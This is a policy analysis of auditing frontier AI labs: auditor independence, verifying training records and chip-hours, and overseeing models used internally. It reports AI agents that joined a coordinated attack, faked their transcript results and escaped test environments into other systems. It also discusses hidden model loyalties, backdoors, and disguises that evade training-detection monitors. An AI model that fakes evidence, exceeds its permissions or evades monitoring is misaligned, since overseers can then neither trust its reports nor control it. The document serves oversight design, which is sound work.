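OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check still relied on OpenAI, which supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

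About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Auditors of AI labs therefore have a problem that auditors in other industries don't, because the model may tamper with the evidence even when the lab is honest.

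The AI agents that read most of the transcripts for the investigators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. An auditor with enough money and time could repeat the analysis with a different company's model.

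OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. METR said that, apart from the cuts it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

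METR also disclosed that it had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry had influenced its judgement calls during drafting and editing. It stood by its conclusions, and few auditors would be so candid. Still, a lab has some influence over what an auditor writes if it controls the auditor's access to future incidents.

In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. An agency could get part of this sooner with a contract that lets it set the dates and the questions of the investigation after a serious incident.

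### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept free use of the labs' models, including about $400,000 worth from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. Donors cover its costs, and METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But a system of regular audits can't depend on donors staying interested, and commercial auditors need fees.

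The best evidence on how auditors' fees affect their honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. In a two-year trial with the regulator, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

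The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. When the independent engineers measured these emissions, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. In the reformed group, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so better auditors alone don't explain the difference.

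Plants in the reformed group also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The owners apparently expected that the regulator might act on an honest report.

This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the plants at random and had independent measurements. But they introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved without the re-checks. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's safety. An auditor who invents a smoke reading can expect a second reading to expose it, but two honest auditors might disagree about a model's safety.

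An agency could still copy most of the design. Suppose the five leading labs each need a moderate audit costing $1 million, and a second team repeats a fifth of the work for another $200,000. Each lab would pay $1.2 million into a pool, which is 0.012% of Dunmore's yearly revenue. The agency would draw an auditor for each lab from an approved list.

The approved list would be short. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* credits a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, with the strongest independent work. A random draw from so few names would offer little variety, and some might have to drop out because they do business with the lab. Labs would also worry about an auditor who had recently seen a rival's secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and want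 someone other than the lab to pay for audits at the high level. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, like the one Congress created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal.

### Credit ratings and Boeing's engineers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the borrowers. Moody's made the change for corporate bonds about four years before Standard & Poor's did. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that while only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's charged borrowers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

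A borrower could also approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The consequences were worst for mortgage securities, where a few banks brought the agencies most of their business. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees don't explain all of these downgrades, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some borrowers, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never adopted the plan.

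Boeing illustrates the risk of relying on a company's own employees to check its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised aircraft makers' engineers to approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people had this role, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. The engineers had the expertise and access that outside auditors of AI often lack, but Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

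A U.S. House committee investigated after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react to the software, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Some of the engineers who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the engineers individually and prohibited the company from interfering with their work.

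Labs might suggest a similar arrangement, because their own staff understand the models best. For example, Dunmore could nominate 20 of its safety engineers to approve models for the Pentagon. They would notice more than most outsiders, but Dunmore would still control their promotions, which could discourage them from blocking a release. If an agency accepted this arrangement, it should at least approve each engineer, have a say in any dismissal, and repeat some of the tests itself.

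### Independence from the government

If the government chooses the auditors, they may avoid looking for faults that benefit the government. Dillingham and colleagues worry about models with a hidden loyalty to the president or other executive officials. Such a model might leave damaging facts out of an intelligence summary, or put the administration's preferred option first in a policy memo. Federal testers have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but less reason to look for one that favours their own superiors.

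A lab might build such a model without being ordered to, in order to please the executive branch, which awards contracts, controls exports of AI chips and can bring antitrust cases. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether federal testers had looked for this. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the current federal review covers, and the process may be classified.

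Dillingham and colleagues give no example of such a loyalty in a real product, so their case rests on motive and opportunity. They want Congress to set up a technical team that would report to it and test the models that government offices use. This seems worthwhile because it would add a tester with different superiors.

Until then, they suggest that independent researchers test the commercial versions, which many officials also use. This is a weaker safeguard, because auditors who can only question a model may miss a planted goal. These tests would also miss any change a lab made only to the version it supplies for classified networks. The congressional team would need security clearances and access to the weights and training data.

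### The auditors due under the White House accord

The six companies that signed the accord are supposed to hire their auditors by the end of December. None appears to have publicly named one for this purpose yet. The published terms require the auditor to be external and independent, which rules out an arrangement like Boeing's. But they do not adopt the main reforms from Gujarat, so each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays the bill, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

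There is also no published minimum for access, so an auditor could work at the limited level or below it. The auditors' task under the accord is to assess whether a company's internal controls work, which is narrower than assessing whether its safety claims are true. If Dunmore's rules required a manager to sign a test report before each release, an auditor could confirm that a manager had signed every report without checking whether the tests were good enough.

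The government does not hire these auditors, which gives them some distance from the executive branch. But the companies want federal contracts, so a company might hesitate to hire an auditor known for looking for political loyalties.

A company can exceed these terms, for example by using an evaluator that takes no fee, giving it access to training records, and letting it publish its findings. But the company is also free to hire a consulting firm for three weeks and show the report only to its board.

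## Access to training records

No official or auditor can watch an entire training run, so anyone who later wants to know how a lab made a model has to rely on what the lab's staff and machines recorded at the time.

### What a training run leaves behind

At Dunmore, the imaginary lab, a researcher who wants to train a model requests chips through scheduling software. The software logs which chips the job gets and when it starts and stops. The training program keeps a list of the data it reads, saves a checkpoint every few hours and stores its settings. Testers later add their results.

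| Record | What an official can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule | Which project had which chips, and when | Whether the job matched its label |
| Chip-hours | How much computing time each project took | How efficiently the chips worked |
| Data list | What the lab says it trained the model on | Whether the lab added anything else |
| Checkpoints | How the weights changed during training | What caused each change, unless somebody re-runs that part |
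| Reward settings | Which outputs the lab rewarded in post-training | What the model learned as a side effect |
| Test results | How each version scored, including the poor scores | Whether staff deleted other results |

Auditors could use a lab's reward settings to answer questions on which they now have to trust the lab, such as whether it has trained its model's written reasoning to look readable.

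### Are the records accurate?

Officials can test accuracy by sampling. Suppose that a fraction *f* of Dunmore's records is false, and the officials pick *n* records at random from a large set. Each one has a chance of 1 − *f* of being true, so the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, officials who check a sample of 100 have a 63% chance of finding at least one false record, and checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is large, so a sample of 300 works as well for 10 million records as for 100,000. If each check takes an hour, Dunmore's six resident officials could finish 300 in little more than a week.

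The officials must choose the records themselves and be able to recognise false ones. If 1% of the records are false, officials who examine a sample of 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they recognise every false record they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 78%. They need something to compare each record with. For example, they could check an entry in the job schedule against the chip's log, or a test score against the model's saved answers.

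A dishonest lab would falsify as little as possible. Changing one of 100,000 entries might hide where some of the training data came from, and a random sample of 300 entries would have a 0.3% chance of including the altered one. The officials should therefore check every important record for the largest jobs and for any model the government buys, and use random samples for the rest.

Dunmore could also rewrite a log after learning that somebody wanted to see it. The government could easily guard against this by having the lab send it a hash of each log every night. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the contents of a well-protected file from the code. An official who opens the log a year later can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed it since that night, but not whether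 it was true in the first place.

### Is anything missing?

Officials can't find withheld records by sampling the ones Dunmore hands over. They have to start from something else, such as a chip or an electricity bill, and ask for the record that should match it. METR used this approach at OpenAI when it checked the transcripts against the agents' message board.

Computing time is a good place to start because officials can work out the total for themselves. Dunmore's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month of 720 hours. Suppose that its records account for 93% of them. About 5 million chip-hours are missing. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing time is enough for about 7 × 10^24 operations:

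5 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^24

The missing time would provide about 7% of the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Dunmore couldn't have secretly trained a model of that size in one month, but it could in 14 months if the same amount of time went missing every month. One month's missing time would be enough for smaller runs. It would provide more than 20 times the computing that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists for GPT-3, OpenAI's best model of 2020. It would also be enough for a thousand distillation runs like the $10,000 ones attributed to DeepSeek.

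A lab doesn't have to account for every chip-hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The acceptable share depends on the rule. To rule out a secret run of 10^25 operations within a month, Dunmore would have to keep unexplained chip-hours below about 10% of the total. For 10^24 operations, the limit would be about 1%.

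### Checking the total

The figure of 72 million is right only if Dunmore has 100,000 chips. Officials can compare its inventory with the manufacturer's invoices and then count the chips in the building. Chips have serial numbers, so officials can also check that the lab hasn't sold or moved any. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start such counts within a year.

Shavit proposes a stronger version, in which each chip saves a hash of the weights in its memory at occasional, random moments. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and ask the lab to explain every hash on them. With 100,000 chips, they would need to inspect only about 60 a year for a 90% chance of catching a run slightly larger than 10^26 operations. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 would take over 24,000 inspections a year. The method depends on special software built into the chips, so a contract signed today couldn't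 rely on it.

Electricity use can help distinguish idle chips from busy ones. Suppose a busy chip and its cooling use one kilowatt and an idle chip uses a fifth of that. The site would use about 68 million kilowatt-hours in the month if Dunmore's missing 5 million chip-hours were idle, and 72 million if they were busy. An ordinary meter can measure that difference, although the power used by the declared jobs also varies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting a meter on the supply to each server, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

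Cloud bills cover the chips that Dunmore rents. Officials can compare its payments with the cloud companies' invoices, and the invoices with the job schedules. This is probably the weakest of the checks, because a subsidiary or business partner could rent the chips with no apparent link to the lab. The contract should cover computing that anyone buys on Dunmore's behalf and let officials ask the cloud companies directly.

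### Hiding a run without leaving a gap

A lab can also make the totals match by exaggerating how long a declared job took, because chip-hours don't translate directly into work done. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may do from less than 1% to about 90% of the work it is theoretically capable of, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up.

An official can estimate how many chip-hours a training run should have taken. As a rule of thumb, the number of operations in a run is six times the number of weights times the number of words or word fragments in the data. For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion word fragments, this gives 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about 8.3 million chip-hours at Dunmore's usual speed. If Dunmore attributes 12 million chip-hours to this run, its engineers should be able to explain the extra 3.7 million.

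An honest but inefficient lab could look guilty. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Gensyn trained a small model with unusually slow software so that outsiders could check its work. Ordinary software would have run about five times as fast on the same chips. An inspector who assumed normal efficiency would have concluded that about four-fifths of the computing time had gone to something else. Baker and colleagues suggest basing such estimates on the efficiency that is achievable in practice and offering technical help to labs that fall short.

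Dunmore might instead label a training run as ordinary customer use. Sensors could expose this, at least on chips that are not supposed to do any training. In most large training runs the chips complete each step together, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested software that looks for this rhythm in a simulated data centre. The software detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

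They also tried eight disguises, and only one worked: varying the work in each step by an extreme amount. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, this disguise raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. If that holds at full scale, the lab would need two to four times as many chip-hours for the secret run, and would have to hide the extra chip-hours too.

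Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether training can be detected from the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip most labs use for training. A monitor calibrated only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of training, including training disguised in five different ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while those recordings are being made, the monitor can miss later training, so officials should supervise the recording and choose when to make it.

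### Why an honest lab has gaps

Gensyn's run took 29.5 days, but the chips were training for only 27.8 of them. The engineers spent the rest of the time, about 6% of the total, correcting failures and dealing with other problems. This happened on a cluster of only 48 chips, at a company that wanted outsiders to check everything, so a gap of 7% at Dunmore would not be suspicious in itself.

Chips stand idle while engineers repair a cable or wait for the next job. When a run crashes, it loses everything since the last checkpoint, and the lab may not count the lost work. Two computer systems may record different end times for the same job. Staff may also test new chips for weeks before adding them to the scheduling software.

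The officials should ask for evidence of each cause. Repair tickets can show which machines were broken, low power readings can show which chips were idle, and checkpoint dates can show how much work was lost in crashes. Suppose that Dunmore explains 4.5 million of the missing 5 million chip-hours with such evidence. The remaining half a million would still be enough to train GPT-3 twice, but the officials would have only a tenth as much to investigate. They could start with any chips whose hours are unexplained month after month, because breakdowns should affect different chips each month.

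### Re-running part of the training

Matching totals don't prove that a lab trained a model in the way it claims. Officials could check by repeating the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. In 2023 Shavit set out a cheaper approach for governments, based on other researchers' earlier work on proving who had trained a model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) then developed and tested several of the checks.

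The lab keeps what they call a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model used it, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. An official can then check part of the run:

1. The lab hands over the transcript, or hashes of everything in it, so that it can't change anything later.
2. The official picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, a computer repeats the training with the listed data and code.
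4. The official compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The two should be nearly the same, but they are rarely identical because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The official therefore has to allow for a small difference.

Suppose Dunmore's transcript divides a run into 1,000 segments, and officials re-run 20 of them, using about 2% of the original compute. If the lab secretly added data in 200 segments, the officials have about a 99% chance of picking at least one of them. If it added data in only five, the chance falls to about 10%. Missing those five matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

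Choi and colleagues also devised a test that takes less computation and that officials can apply to every segment. A model usually performs slightly better on data it has just trained on than on similar data it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data it was supposedly just trained on, the lab may have skipped that data or invented the checkpoint. Running the new tests on 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The tests can't detect data the lab secretly added, though, because the official doesn't know what to test for.

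The main experiments used a model with 124 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data during training, so the lab can't fix the list of data in advance. This is a serious limitation because labs rely on reinforcement learning in post-training. Researchers have also found ways to forge records that pass some checks of this kind, so a successful re-run is good evidence but not proof.

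### What the newer methods add

Work published in 2026 has made re-running training more exact and has begun to reduce what a lab must reveal. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights, making every computer perform each calculation in the same order and round it in the same way. Anyone can repeat a step of the training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers, so even a small change to that step would be detectable. A lab would be unlikely to accept the method's fivefold cost for a frontier model, but might for a small model that the government needed to trust completely.

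*ReplayAudit* (2026) achieved exact repetition with much less overhead by concentrating on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It reproduced all 2,100 steps tested, on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, and training ran 9% to 11% slower in most of the tests. In another test, a cheating trainer recorded a false step in a run with 20 parts. A public source of random numbers chose three parts to check, so that neither side could influence the choice, and the audit caught the false step. This took some luck, because a random choice of three parts out of 20 includes any particular part only 15% of the time.

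*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every training update as it happens. The software adds a compact fingerprint of the weights and data to a signed chain of entries, and it immediately re-runs about 1% of the updates. An outsider can later check whether particular data went into the model, but doesn't learn the training method. In the main tests, on models of up to 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19%. It caught both secret additions and omissions at the levels that other research has found harmful. However, the recording program runs on the trainer's own computers, and the practical version depends on the trainer being unable to take the program apart or imitate it. A government should be wary of assuming this about a frontier lab, which has some of the best programmers in the world.

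A zero-knowledge proof could keep even more secret. It is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a lab could prove that a model of a declared design achieves a claimed score on chosen test data, without showing the auditor the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that certifying one such property can take the same amount of work however long the training took, whereas other proofs have to cover every update. However, certifying only the score tells the auditor how well the model performs and little about how the lab made it.

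Proofs that cover all of training are still far too slow. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that they are much harder than proofs about a model's use, because training takes a long time, often involves random choices, and builds each step on the one before. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes almost a second per update for a model with just 10 million weights.

All of these methods check only the runs that a lab has declared. Shavit notes that publishing hashes of training transcripts wouldn't prove that a lab had trained nothing else. A government therefore also needs to account for the lab's chip-hours, and it could start now with meters, invoices and job schedules. Re-running a frontier model's training would first require larger tests, and probably a method that covers reinforcement learning.

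### Trade secrets and leaks

Labs have good reasons to limit access. Dunmore's training code, choice of data and reward settings may be worth more than the model they produced, because a rival could use them to build its next model. The government also buys from Dunmore's competitors, and an official who reads Dunmore's records this year might work for one of them later. Each extra copy of the records gives spies another target. A list of training data could help authors sue over copyright. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the lab to disclose confidential data, weights and code, and Scher and Thiergart consider code particularly sensitive.

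These objections apply much less to some records than to others. A competitor would learn little from Dunmore's electricity use or a list of broken chips. The number of chip-hours per project is more revealing, since it could show when the next model is due, but not how to build it. Officials can do most of the accounting for missing hours with these records alone, so a lab can't reasonably cite trade secrets to withhold all of them.

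Dunmore could provide a reading room in its building, where officials would read the sensitive records on the lab's computers and take no copies away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. A reading room makes leaks less likely but slows the work, particularly if officials can't use their own software to search millions of entries. The lab should at least let them run agreed search programs there and keep the hash of every file they read, so that they can tell at the next visit whether any of the files have changed.

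Limited disclosure goes further, because no official reads the file. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The lab first gives the inspectors hashes of its records. It later loads the records onto the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports only whether the results match. Inspectors could use the same cluster to answer other questions, such as whether Dunmore trained the Pentagon's model on the outputs of a Chinese one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for chip-hours, in which a lab proves that its declared jobs add up to the capacity of its data centres without revealing what the jobs contain.

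Scher and Thiergart think a trusted cluster would be hard to set up, but they are considering rival countries that might suspect each other of tampering with the chips. An American agency and an American lab should find it easier to agree on a cluster. It would need hardware similar to what the lab used, which could be expensive. To save money, Choi and colleagues suggest that the lab repeat a segment of training on its own chips and save many more checkpoints, so that inspectors need to re-run only a small piece between two of them.

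Under limited disclosure, officials get answers only to the questions they think to ask. Someone reading the reward settings might notice that Dunmore had started rewarding its model for agreeing with government officials, even if nobody had thought to ask about it. If the government will rely on a model, a few cleared officials should therefore be able to read its reward settings and data list in the reading room. They have less need to see the weights and training code, which could stay on the offline cluster unless a check fails.

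Dunmore can easily afford to keep the records. If it saves 1,000 checkpoints of two terabytes each, storing them at an assumed $20 per terabyte costs $40,000 a month. Even if the extra data needed to resume training made each checkpoint four times as large, storage would cost $160,000 a month, which Dunmore earns in about ten minutes. Baker and colleagues suggest that labs could store programs securely until inspectors have better ways to check them. Before training starts, the contract has to require the lab to keep its records, because officials can't re-run a segment whose checkpoints the lab has already deleted.

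## Access to models used inside the lab

Training records show how a lab made a model but contain little about what the model does once the lab's staff start using it. Staff often start using a model weeks before anyone outside the lab hears of it.

### What tests before release miss

Most government testing happens shortly before release, when the lab may already have been using the model for a while. Axios reported in May 2026, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, and that its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing in revised form. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If officials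 had spent the 30 days before the announcement reviewing the model, staff would already have had it for at least 12 days when the review began. OpenAI was also using a better model internally within a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra.

The version that officials test may also differ from the one the staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that labs often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read the company's code or launch training runs. Testing whether the public version refuses to help with a weapon doesn't show what an internal agent would do with permission to edit training code. CAISI avoids part of this problem because developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). Those tests measure a model's capabilities but don't show which permissions the lab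 gives it.

In *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024), Apollo Research asked for evaluations before internal deployment. Its fuller paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), predicted that the most advanced systems would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them. The argument then rested largely on incentives, but there have since been accidents as well. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

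Labs still disagree on whether to test models before using them widely inside the company. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one company had completed its external safety tests before broad internal use, another had completed them afterwards, and a third had completed only some beforehand. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still advised OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use.

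### What an inspector would ask for

An inspector needs six kinds of record, and some way of checking each that doesn't depend on the person who wrote it.

| Record | What it should contain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model register | Every version in use, its parent model, start date and purpose | Compare it with the weights loaded on the chips |
| Access list | Which staff, programs and other models can call each version | Try to call the model from an account that isn't listed |
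| Permissions | What each agent can read, change or start | Have a test agent attempt something forbidden |
| Activity logs | Instructions, actions and results | Compare them with the logs of the machines the agent used |
| Incident reports | Failures and near misses, with the lab's response | Start from monitoring alerts and look for the matching report |
| AI's share of research | Work done by models, and how much of it people review | Pick changes at random and ask who reviewed them |

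At Dunmore, the imaginary lab, a register entry might state that 180 employees and 4,000 agents can call a certain model, and that the model can edit training code but can't read its own weights. The claim about the weights is easy to test. Restricting a model's permissions limits the damage when monitoring fails. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes. They suggest that evaluators ask why the others are exempt and examine how agents obtain extra permissions.

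AI's share of the research is the hardest of the six to define. Dario Amodei said in late 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's code, a figure *Internal Deployment Gaps* cites. The share of code is easy to measure but doesn't show who decides what to build. In their earlier paper on disclosure, Charnock and colleagues propose more useful questions, such as how long agents work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training software a human expert reviews.

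The proportion of changes that experts review needs to be broken down by the type of software affected. If agents make 20,000 changes to Dunmore's code in a month and experts review 95% of them, 1,000 go unreviewed. Those are of little concern if they all affect software for drawing charts, but they are a serious problem if they affect the software that monitors the agents.

### What the law already requires

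California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Their published safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps*, the state may pass the summaries to the federal government, so the Pentagon could ask for them, but it would receive the lab's conclusions without the test data behind them.

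New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules and adds a register. Large developers must file a statement with a state office and renew it every two years. The state can use the register to see which companies to watch, but it doesn't list their internal models. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of whether large developers comply with its own law, according to the paper on embedded assessments.

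Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But the company doesn't have to write this report until it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mostly receive the company's general safety framework.

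Lawyers could argue that the Act reaches further, because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps* finds this reading plausible but untested. Even if it is correct, an American agency would gain little, since the reports go to European officials.

The draft SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by requiring government testing before internal use. The main difficulty would be deciding when that use begins. Researchers try out partly trained models every day, so banning all such trials until officials had finished testing would halt much of the lab's work. A workable version might allow experiments in a sandbox and require testing before a model gets access to real code, training runs or other staff's work.

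The current federal review may restrict internal use in practice. Fortune, citing Axios, reported that labs must keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who opens it and limits on employees' access. The government hasn't published the rules, so outsiders can't tell how strict the limits are. Even strict limits would come too late if staff had already used the model for six weeks before the review.

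### What the labs have promised

The pledges of September 2026 cover internal deployment in principle. Apollo Research describes them as a commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators will be able to follow the company's decisions about how it builds and deploys its models, but acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

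Apollo's team at OpenAI will look for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control, including during internal deployment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the team's access has agreed limits, which Apollo can describe publicly. Readers will therefore know roughly which uses nobody examined, and a government customer could ask OpenAI about them.

The White House accord is vaguer. It is two pages long and leaves most of the detail to the companies. Its first commitment, in Mascellino's summary, is to monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and to make sure the models don't break into other systems.

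### Versions missing from the register

A register includes only the models that the lab enters in it. Staff copy a model, train it a little further for one task, and copy it again. One tested model can become dozens of versions within weeks, some with fewer safeguards than the original. If the lab registers only officially named models, a version called "experiment 14" could do important work for months without appearing in the register.

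Dunmore's servers could record the hash of any weights they load, which stays the same if the file is renamed, and officials could check each night for hashes that aren't in the register. Retraining defeats this check because it changes the weights and so the hash. The register should therefore list the version each model was retrained from. Officials who doubt an entry can compare the two sets of weights on Dunmore's own computers, since a lightly retrained model usually remains numerically close to the original.

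A version that runs on servers without this recording software would escape the nightly check, but it would still use chips. Chip-hour records can reveal it if the lab counts the computing used to run models as carefully as the computing used to train them. METR found that labs vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use.

### When use becomes deployment

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff, the amount of computing or the importance of the work, so the lab can choose the meaning that suits it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, has a larger gap. It defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so its ban on deploying a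 model that breaks the rules would not apply to a model used only inside the lab.

Gradual changes can make an assessment out of date. *Internal Deployment Gaps* describes a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. The system may be far more capable by March, even though the company can call each change minor. A contract could prevent this by requiring the lab to compare each version with the last one it tested instead of with the previous day's version.

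The paper compares two ways of setting the definition. A rule could depend on what the model does, such as whether it handles sensitive systems, or on how much computing power the lab uses to run it. A rule based on what the model does is closer to the risk but relies on the lab's description of the work. Officials can measure computing power themselves, but a rule based on it would miss a model that did something dangerous with little computing power.

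An agency could require registration based on both what a model does and how much it is used. Dunmore might have to register any version that edits training code, produces training data or evaluates other models, and any version that reaches 10,000 chip-hours of use, about what 14 chips provide in a month.

### More logs than anyone can read

Suppose Dunmore's agents run a million sessions in a quarter and an official needs ten minutes to read one. Six officials working full time would read about 18,000 of them, or less than 2%.

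AI can read transcripts faster than people can, but it is expensive. According to the paper on embedded assessments, METR and Redwood Research spent about $400,000 on computing to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, or about $310 each, although the total also covered reading the agents' message board. At that price, analysing the transcripts of a million sessions would cost about $310 million, more than the ceiling on any of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. Cheaper models could do a first pass, but they would miss more.

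Random sampling can find common problems but is unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage. To find one, officials should choose sessions by what the agent accessed. If 5,000 of the million sessions involved model weights, training code or monitoring settings, the six officials could read all of them in less than four weeks.

They should make the selection from the logs of the storage and training systems, not from the agents' transcripts. In the Hugging Face case, some agents faked their results, and the investigators estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because machines had reset or shut down early. An agent can't easily delete the record of its access from the log of a storage system it doesn't control.

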